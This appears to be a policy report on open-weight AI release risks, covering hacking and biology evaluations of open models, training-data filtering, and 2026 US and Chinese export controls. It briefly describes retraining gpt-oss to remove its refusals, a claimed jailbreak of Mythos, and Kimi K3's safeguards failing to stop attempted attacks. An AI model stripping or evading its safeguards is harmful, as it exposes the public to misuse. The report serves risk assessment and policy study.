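Suppose ten developers could each publish a model that would do more harm than good. Each considers the matter honestly and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The probability that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With enough developers, a 5% error rate for each produces a 40% chance of at least one bad release. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and showed that it can arise even if nobody is selfish or reckless. Everyone in the paper's model wants the best outcome and makes random mistakes in both directions, but the most optimistic person's estimate determines whether anyone acts. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many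 other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Their main remedies are to pool evidence, to let the group decide, or to demand a wider margin of safety before acting alone. They calculate how wide the margin should be when both the true values and the errors follow a standard bell curve. If only one person can act, that person should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. If two people can act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four can, above 1. Biologists decided as a group in 1974, when many agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines.

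The 40% figure depends on the ten developers making independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a bad release could be close to 5%. But companies that need revenue and publicity probably misjudge in favour of release more often than the disinterested people in the model.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* challenges the idea itself, arguing that people wrongly assume the curse afflicts any group of agents, however they reason. A developer who notices that nine others have held back can take their restraint as evidence for being more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational agents would do this, but doubt that real people can.

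They have a harder time with history, conceding that it is unclear whether the world would be better off if people had always followed the group, because dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now call progress. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. The reply is good for ordinary disputes, in which the worst outcome is tolerable, but weaker for a release that might help somebody start a pandemic, since a long record of harmless or useful defiance gives little information about rare disasters.

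The curse can also produce too much restraint. When everyone in a group has to agree, the most pessimistic member decides, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. A rule requiring every government to approve each open model would block some releases that would leave the world better off.

### How well open models can hack

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. One test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 got to step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, got to step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

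K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and its designers had built in a route through it.

In a second test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, while the most capable models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases.

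How much danger K3 added depends on which models it is compared with. It performed well below the best closed models but better than every earlier open model. Open models are the better baseline for most purposes, because the provider of a closed model can block an attacker's requests. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

It is hard to design safeguards that stop attackers without hindering defenders. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) included 30 openly malicious requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack but stated no malicious purpose. Security staff use the same kind of task to find out whether a flaw in their own software is serious, so a model that refused all such tasks would be less useful to them.

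Price matters as well. UK AISI estimates that a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro doesn't get as far. A hospital testing its own defences would also benefit from the lower price.

### What the biology tests found

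The worst harm in biology could be far larger than in most cyberattacks, so even a small increase in p would matter. OpenAI examined this risk before it published its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars of computing. They retrained the model to comply with dangerous requests and to become as good as possible at biology and hacking. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

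Even in that form, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below the level it calls "High". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that some other open model already scored about as well as the released version on most of the tests, and OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss.

This is a good way to test an open model because it measures what a determined attacker could do with the weights, not just how the model behaves on release day. The team did not retrain the other open models in the same way, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, so the marginal risk was probably even smaller than the results suggest. But the results apply to the open models of mid-2025, and a developer can't rely on them for a much stronger model today.

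Two studies from February 2026 tested people rather than models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) was a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted virology tasks in a laboratory. One group could use language models, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The true success rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though mostly by margins that could be due to chance.

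*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much clearer effect on work done at a computer. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, their average score rose from 5% to 28%.

The studies suggest that the AI of 2025 gave beginners a lot of knowledge but did not reliably give them the manual skill to use it. That gap protects people, but it may be closing. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at working out why a laboratory procedure has failed, which is the kind of help a beginner needs. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, the model answered much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

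Nobody is known to have caused a catastrophe with an open model. *Beyond the Binary* warns against treating this as evidence of safety. Even a disaster with a 5% chance of happening each year has an 86% chance of not happening over three years. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, notes that leading developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern.

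### Removing dangerous material before training

If anyone can strip out the safeguards a developer adds at the end, the developer can instead avoid teaching the model the dangerous material in the first place. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. It removed data related to cyberattacks from the text the model learned from and the exercises it practised on, but kept general programming. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

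In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the version it released solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores from the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
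| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the precautions | 90.5% |

The precautions doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it is still far better at hacking than K3 was. Without the precautions, its success rate would have been 57 percentage points higher than K3's, and they reduced that gain by about a sixth.

The better argument for what Moonshot did is about marginal risk. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also an open model, scored 85.7%. K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than V4.1-Flash without the precautions, but was worse with them. At least on this test, Moonshot kept its release from adding to the hacking ability people could already download. But if each company only has to stay below the most dangerous model already available, one careless release raises the limit for all the others.

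How long the reduction lasts depends on whether users can restore the missing knowledge. Tse and colleagues regard filtering training data as one of the most durable protections. In recent studies, models that had never learned the dangerous material resisted harmful retraining much better than models that had learned it and been corrected afterwards, and they did just as well on unrelated tasks. But users can still give such a model the missing information, for example by letting it search documents.

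OpenAI had a less encouraging result. It roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable model trained on the full amount. Halving may be too little, because a model can learn a great deal from the remaining half. Hacking knowledge may be even harder to filter out, since a model that understands software well enough to repair a flaw also understands much of what an attacker needs.

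### What defenders gain

The same abilities also help people protect themselves. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending anyone a description of its software's weaknesses. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 after the attack on their systems because closed models had refused to analyse the attacker's code.

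Repairs can also spread. If an engineer in Brazil uses an open model to find a flaw in a free software library and publishes the correction, everyone who uses the library can install it. The correction is a global public good in the strict sense, but it protects only those who install it, and attackers can read it and target those who haven't.

The balance therefore depends on timing. Tse and colleagues think open release lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than attackers gain new abilities. In UK AISI's tests, open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. UK AISI says this lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models a chance to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download something similar.

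Countries differ in how well they can use that time. A bank with a large security team may repair its systems in days, while a district hospital may run the same unrepaired software for years. Tse and colleagues consider a society's resilience when judging whether a model is safe to publish, so the same model could be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another. But a developer can't restrict a model published online to resilient countries, and attackers anywhere can target victims in the least prepared ones.

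There is much less evidence on defence than on attack. Testers can count how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes, but it is harder to count the attacks prevented by repairing a flaw in time. The calculation at the start of this section depends on both numbers, and so far only the first has been measured at all well.

### The dangers of holding back

Restricting access to AI also harms people, and they are harder to identify. Suppose a medical model would give 100,000 people a benefit worth $1,000 each per year. Delaying it for six months costs them $50 million. A delay meant to prevent a $1 billion disaster is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of that disaster by more than five percentage points. Almost no delay could meet that standard for a model that reads chest X-rays, but a reduction of a small fraction of a percentage point would be enough for a model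 that could teach a beginner to make a dangerous virus, because the possible harm is so much larger.

Delays in access to AI often do the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives. If a diagnostic tool arrives six months late, a patient in Lima who can see a specialist loses little, but one who lives a day's travel from the nearest doctor may lose a great deal. This is why the UN's Advisory Body counted the underuse of AI as a risk in its own right.

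Restricting access can also leave countries undefended. Shen (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it limited access to selected American organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Those organisations could start repairs early, and any repairs to widely used software also benefited people in other countries. But they were not going to examine a payment system that a Zambian bank had written for itself, and the bank will face attackers with similar tools once open models catch up. Even countries with hosted access can lose it overnight, as they did in June after the American order on Anthropic's models.

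The largest danger is probably concentrated power. In the calculation, fewer users means less danger, which is reasonable if all users are alike. But a government or company that alone controls a very capable system could do far more damage than any criminal. It could spy on its opponents, break into other countries' networks or crowd out every competitor, and nobody else would have the tools to resist. Restricting access might lower the number of users (n) and the chance that each one misuses the system (p), but raise the harm that misuse causes (H).

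Tse and colleagues count protection against this among the benefits of open weights, which they say lower barriers to entry and give more people influence over how AI develops. That is true, but publishing the weights doesn't distribute the chips needed to run the model. If a large company has 100,000 chips and a ministry has 64, both can run the same model, but the company can run about 1,500 times as many copies.

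## What happened when Washington and Beijing restricted their own leading models in 2026?

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments each moved to control foreign access to AI built by their own companies. In June the US Commerce Department issued a sudden order to Anthropic that cut people off from an online service and lasted about three weeks. In October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and required companies to start registering some exports immediately. The draft controls cover transfers of the technology behind online services but, unlike the American order, do not restrict the services themselves.

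### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government about its two newest models. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5 was for cybersecurity professionals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

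Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC). Americans lost access too, although the order was aimed at foreigners. Anthropic's other models kept working.

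The letter cited national security but gave no details. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Another official told Axios, as 9to5Mac relayed, that the department acted after a company claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get around its safeguards. Anthropic understood the complaint to be about Fable. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws in a body of code. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

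This argument about marginal risk is a good one if the demonstration was all the evidence the government had. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government published neither the letter nor its evidence. According to The Straits Times, American officials also worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse American models. That concern explains an order based on nationality better than the jailbreak does, since American criminals could use it too.

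Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the order's likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but the analysis calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It also contrasts the order with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. In May 2025 the department had announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on AI exports, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

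Nobody explained why the order named only Anthropic. Some people suspected retaliation, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. A dispute over testing is another possible reason. On 2 June an executive order had asked companies to submit models for a voluntary 30-day test before release. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says Anthropic released Fable without doing so. Anthropic says it tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and UK AISI for weeks before the launch. Both accounts could be true if that testing took place outside the new scheme.

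Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but that this order met none of those conditions.

### Foreign reactions and the end of the order

By June, Anthropic had given institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, access to Mythos to look for weaknesses in important systems. The order cut off such defenders, as well as any attackers, from the newest version. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that within days Japan was suggesting it might use OpenAI's models for cybersecurity instead. But OpenAI is also American, and the Commerce Department could send it the same letter.

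In South Korea, the founder of the AI company Upstage argued for as much self-reliance as possible. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected governments and companies to explore suppliers outside the United States, including the makers of capable Chinese open models.

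Z.ai quickly made the same point, writing that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Its shares rose more than 30% on the next trading day, but it had also just released GLM-5.2, which may account for much of the rise. Gordon notes that the four most-used models on OpenRouter the previous week all came from Chinese companies, but most of that week came before the order. Price was already a good reason to use Chinese models, since a million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

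The Commerce Department cancelled the restrictions on both models after about three weeks of consultations, according to FDD. A Shenzhen government trade digest listed the revocation on 6 July. The Straits Times says that controls on Fable ended after new safeguards were in place, but that Mythos remained available only to some "trusted" US organisations. Foreign banks and ministries therefore still lacked access to Mythos, the best tool for finding flaws in their own software, when the order ended.

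FDD supports limits on dangerous models but criticised the "self-induced whiplash", which it said had driven more American firms to Chinese models. It wanted the government to agree with allies in advance on how to share such capabilities. Unlike a letter that arrived on a Friday evening, a standing rule on which models allies would get, and when, would let them plan ahead.

### The talks in Beijing

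While the American order was in force, Chinese officials were discussing limits of their own. Reuters reported in early July that the commerce ministry had met with leading technology companies over the previous month, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The state planning agency also attended. Reuters cited three unnamed people and received no response from the officials or the companies.

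Two of those people said the talks covered both closed and more open models. One said officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology, and limiting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. The scope was still undecided, and any limits might apply only to future models.

A roundtable of Chinese legal experts had proposed a three-tier design in May, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China. The proposal is much closer to what the Venice scientists wanted than to anything in China's diplomatic texts.

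Two of the sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, which Washington might use to attack Chinese software. That worry is a good reason for China to build defences or a similar model, but a weaker reason to stop foreigners from using Chinese models, unless officials feared that somebody would use those against China too.

Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi encouraged open source in his Shanghai speech, and later that month Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Some observers concluded that China had chosen openness, but Webster (2026) disagreed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* He noted that Xi's first theme was openness but his second was security and control, and that the phrase "open source and openness" dates from a 2017 AI plan, written before today's language models existed. Chinese rules on generative AI likewise give equal emphasis to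 development and security. Webster argued that Beijing wanted both openness and security, recognised the tension between them, and had not yet decided how to balance them.

He also infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because they could have stopped it and did not. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that officials had assessed the models. They might have had no procedure for doing so, in which case their inaction would be weaker evidence of how they viewed the risk.

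Webster doubts that dissidents running open models would prompt a clampdown, because the state already monitors Chinese cyberspace closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Prestige and the commercial benefits of openness weigh against a clampdown. Chinese companies also have too few chips to serve everyone themselves, and publishing the weights lets others supply the hardware.

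### Announcement No. 48

The measure that China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published on 16 October has two parts with different legal force. One is a draft addition to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, and it was open for public comment until 15 November. The other, a duty to register, took effect on the day of publication.

The draft adds 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 5 in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, which companies could export only with a licence.

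Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price before exporting a listed technology. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also applies to exports already under way. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

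The announcement requires companies to register but does not say that they must wait for approval. The ministry still learns from registrations who is buying Chinese AI technology, which would help it design a licensing system and decide where a refusal would hurt most.

### What the draft covers

The model thresholds are in the draft's technical annex. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, says the draft would restrict a large model's "core technology" (核心技术) if the model meets any one of three conditions:

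- its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 20,000亿 parameters, which is 2 trillion
- its capabilities are among the top ten in the world

English-language reports give the same figures, though some use "more than" 2 trillion where the Chinese has "at least". The phrase "core technology" is more important because it could include training methods as well as the weights.

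The fixed thresholds for parameters and operations will cover more models each year as companies build larger ones, while the top-ten threshold will always cover ten. Which ten it covers depends on which index officials use, since a model can be eighth on one and fifteenth on another. The ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the list.

The draft also covers several other kinds of AI technology.

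| Subject | Export would need a licence | Export would be illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Models trained on China's "important data" | Models trained on China's "core data" |
| Agents | Those above set performance levels | High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Cyber tools | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code |
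| Computing | AI chip design and fast links for large clusters | |

Chinese data law classes some data as "important" and more sensitive data as "core". 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) gives the Chinese wording of the bans on models trained on core data and on agents for sensitive state uses. The data rules apply to models of any size, so they could cover a small medical model trained on sensitive Chinese records. One reason for such a rule is that people can sometimes extract training data from a model.

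Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The draft would restrict planning technology that can split a job into 20 or more linked steps with at least 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of those steps. It would also restrict technology that coordinates 60 or more agents at once, or that chooses correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90% of the time. Many ordinary commercial agents could probably meet one of these tests soon, if they don't already.

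The draft's distinction between cyber items is reasonable but hard to apply. Software that finds security flaws has legitimate uses, so licensing it makes more sense than banning it, while few legitimate buyers need code that mutates to avoid detection. But a general model such as Kimi K3 can do some of both. If officials count any such model as a cyber tool, the draft covers far more than it appears to.

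### Would Kimi K3 need a licence?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% more than the threshold, and one condition is enough. The training threshold would probably not have applied. A common rule of thumb is:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use per token × training tokens

K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. If the experts hold nearly all of its parameters, it uses about 50 billion at a time. Reaching 10²⁶ training operations would then take about 330 trillion tokens, probably far more than Moonshot used. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need only about 6 trillion. The parameter threshold therefore covers models like K3 that the training threshold would miss.

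But K3's size alone doesn't make it restricted, because the draft exempts technology that has already entered the "public domain" (公共领域) through open-source release or academic papers. The term is looser here than in copyright law, since Moonshot still owns K3 and charges large resellers. 荣 concludes that the new rules will not meaningfully restrict the open version of K3. The same goes for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which falls below the size threshold at 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, doesn't qualify for the exemption because it is closed.

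The rules are almost as lenient toward future open releases as toward past ones. In Xinhua's text of the official questions and answers, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that companies making AI technology open source would get an automatic licence, so they could basically export as soon as they reported. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the Chinese business publication Caixin, likewise reports that past open releases are outside the rules and that future ones can have automatic licences.

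If Moonshot trained a new model the size of K3 that met no other test for control, the requirements for the company would depend on how the model reached foreign users.

| How foreigners would get the model | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| They use it through a website, an app or a programming interface | Nothing |
| Moonshot publishes the weights | An automatic licence |
| Moonshot runs it on its own cloud abroad | Usually an automatic licence |
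| A foreign bank runs an unpublished version on the bank's servers | An ordinary licence |
| Someone downloads the existing K3 file | Nothing |

A ministry in Nairobi that has already downloaded K3 can therefore keep using it. Moonshot would need Beijing's permission to install a better, unpublished model on the ministry's own machines. The controls do not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device.

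Kenya would also be at a disadvantage if it had not signed the WAICO agreement. The spokesperson promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for capacity-building, sharing technology and writing joint rules. This is the first sign that membership could bring privileged access to controlled Chinese technology, and it makes WAICO both more useful to its members and more exclusive.

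### The first registrations

On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), a Next Web article republished by ChinaTechNews, reports that neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

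The word "rights" is odd because the announcement only requires companies to register. Either the post described a notification as if it were an approval, or officials were already using registration to approve exports informally. The difference affects whether a smaller company can publish the same day it registers.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people around the world were already using DeepSeek's models before the approval, if it was one.

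Open releases continued. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became downloadable around the time of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Raschka's comparison of open and closed models dates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to 4 November, nineteen days after the duty to register took effect. These releases suggest that the ministries kept their promise of easy treatment for open models, at least in the first weeks.

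### Do these acts fit what the two governments say?

In a July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching" national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. In October, the spokesperson justified the controls by citing other parts of that speech, including its distinction between inherent and secondary risks and its demand that AI stay under human control. The spokesperson also said the controls followed international practice and targeted no particular country.

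The draft does well on some of Xi's standards. It lets foreigners keep using hosted Chinese models and lets companies keep publishing weights. The ministries published their proposal and gave the public a month to comment, whereas the American order was secret and took effect immediately. Lawyers who took part in earlier consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed some of the AI items after companies raised concerns.

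The Chinese measure, however, fails the standard of shared decision-making, as the American one did. China decided alone which technologies other countries should be able to get, and it defines what counts as "China's core data." Chinese diplomats can still argue that their controls are narrower, but it is now harder for them to argue that a government overstretches the concept of security whenever it controls AI exports on its own authority.

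Yuyuan Tantian contrasted the draft with the American rule of January 2025 and with an "alliance strategy" that it attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, and said China "did not take this path". The draft resembles both more closely than the post suggests. The 2025 rule, which the Trump administration later abandoned, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and exempted those with open weights. China's promise of easier exports to WAICO members is also a modest alliance strategy.

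The order to Anthropic also fits poorly with American rhetoric. The White House had presented American AI as something friendly countries could buy with confidence, but the order cut off both rivals and friends, including America's Pax Silica partners.

### Safety, secrecy or leverage?

China's stated reasons for the controls include preventing misuse and loss of control. The spokesperson warned that criminals or other non-state groups might use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure and endanger people everywhere. The proposed ban on exporting such tools is good evidence of concern about safety, as is the ban on some technology involving dangerous microbes in the list's biomedical section.

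The draft's treatment of models is harder to explain this way. Publishing weights gives a model to everyone permanently, while installing a closed model at a foreign bank gives it to one identifiable customer. A government worried mainly about misuse would examine publication more strictly, but the draft gives publication an automatic licence and requires an ordinary one for the bank installation. Size is also a poor measure of danger, since a small model trained for hacking could do more harm than a huge one trained to translate.

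A desire to prevent the loss of valuable technology explains this pattern better. A company that has published a model has no secret left to protect, but a customer with an unpublished model on its own servers might copy it. The events that trigger registration also closely match the case of Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency blocked the deal, and in August Manus said it would remain independent. 荣 argues that the case did much to bring about the new export rules. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) names protecting core technologies as one aim.

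Bargaining may also have been a motive. American officials had accused Moonshot of building K3 by "distilling" American models, that is, training on their answers, and had threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry denied this and promised to take "all measures necessary" to defend its interests, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. That demand gives Beijing some leverage, and a licensing system would give it more. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the draft to competition with Washington.

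The inclusion of solar technology supports both the leakage and the bargaining explanations, because China leads the world in making solar panels. The spokesperson did cite military and space uses, but a list drawn up purely for AI safety would be unlikely to cover the manufacture of polysilicon, the material for solar cells. The evidence so far points more to protecting technology than to bargaining or safety, although a real concern about safety lies behind the cyber items. Later decisions could change that judgment.

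| If the main motive is | Officials would probably |
|---|---|
| Safety | Test powerful models before publication and refuse licences for dangerous ones, whoever the customer is |
| Preventing leakage | Refuse transfers of valuable unpublished technology, however harmless, and allow open releases |
| Bargaining | Tighten or relax licensing as American policy on chips and sanctions changes |

An open model much better at hacking than any already available for download would be the best test of officials' motives. If they refused to let its developer publish the weights, even inside China, safety would be the likely reason, because a file published in China soon reaches everyone else. If they issued the automatic licence, they would seem less concerned about dangerous AI than their speeches suggest. If they refused the licence during a trade dispute and granted it after a deal, that would suggest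 they were using it to bargain.

Washington's order to Anthropic ended after the company added safeguards, which fits a safety motive. But if Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, a government concerned only with that danger would have restricted GPT-5.5 too.

Webster's account, published two months before Announcement No. 48, fits the draft well, since automatic licences allow openness while keeping the government involved. But the account is hard to disprove, because almost any mix of permission and control would fit a government that wants both. His more specific suggestion about cyber threats is easier to test. The draft already singles out cyber tools, but it allows automatic licences for open releases of general models. The ministry could tighten the rules by replacing those licences with case-by-case review, and companies would already be used to reporting planned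 releases.

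## Can the benefits of AI be shared while dangerous capabilities are held back?

People can get many of AI's benefits without having a copy of a dangerous model. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort the proposals by whether they share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI earns. Nearly all the proposals let a supplier withhold something. But recipients know that a supplier that can refuse dangerous requests can usually refuse ordinary ones too.

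Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants a strong medical model to help nurses diagnose patients and the national laboratory identify unfamiliar viruses. The laboratory needs a model with knowledge of how to grow and handle viruses, which somebody else could use to make a virus more dangerous. The ministry has a small technical team, no large cluster of chips, and patient records it would rather not send abroad.

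| Proposal | What the ministry gets | What it can't do | Who pays | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with guaranteed supply | The strongest model | Inspect the model or run it offline | The ministry, perhaps with a subsidy | The provider or its government |
| Staged release | Early access, if it counts as a defender | Know when the weights will come | The developer, through delayed sales | The provider, until publication |
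| Open release below a threshold | A weaker model to keep and adapt | Get help with advanced virology | The developer for training, the ministry for chips | Nobody, though updates may stop |
| Pooled computing and funds | Time on shared machines | Choose its own hours and uses | Donors and users | The pool's managers, host country or donors |
| Shared tests and tools | A way to check models | Treat patients with them | Governments and developers | Nobody, after publication |
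| Shared applications or revenue | A finished tool, or cash | Shape the underlying model | Donors or AI companies | Whoever pays or updates the tool |

### Hosted access with guaranteed supply

Under this proposal, a contract or an agreement between governments obliges the provider to keep a hosted service running. The provider could give every nurse general medical help but restrict the virology functions to named staff at the national laboratory. No other proposal offers the strongest model with as much protection against misuse.

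Dennis and colleagues calculated that a month's moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 in early 2025, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. For a ministry, the cost per consultation matters more. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, so a 1,000-token answer would cost five cents, or perhaps several times that if the model reasons at length first. Zambia could probably afford this for difficult cases, and a donor could help with the rest. But existing subsidies are small. The US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreigners buy American goods, approved nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023.

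The guarantee is the weak part, as foreign users of Fable found in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. For critical work, staff should regularly practise switching to it. Governments should also negotiate published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies.

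Small countries have little to bargain with. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney proposes that Australia tie itself so closely to American AI companies that cutting off its access would be politically damaging. But it finds that none of Australia's key assets, including critical minerals, provides enough leverage so far. Zambia has copper, but buying AI from both an American and a Chinese company would probably protect it better, since Washington and Beijing are unlikely to cut it off at the same time. If either government demanded exclusivity, as the State Department's draft letter did of its partners, Zambia would lose that protection.

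### Staged release

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes widening access in steps. The American company, which has published two open models named Inkling, calls safe open-weight models "public goods" but opposes publishing weights indiscriminately. Selected defenders would first use a new model on the company's servers to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted groups could adapt the model there with their own data, and safety researchers could examine its inner workings. The company would then give the public monitored access, and later publish the weights if the evidence supported it.

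A hosted model that its staff could adapt would suit the ministry well. They could train it on Zambian diseases and languages, while the company could still monitor use and withdraw access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has an interest in recommending one.

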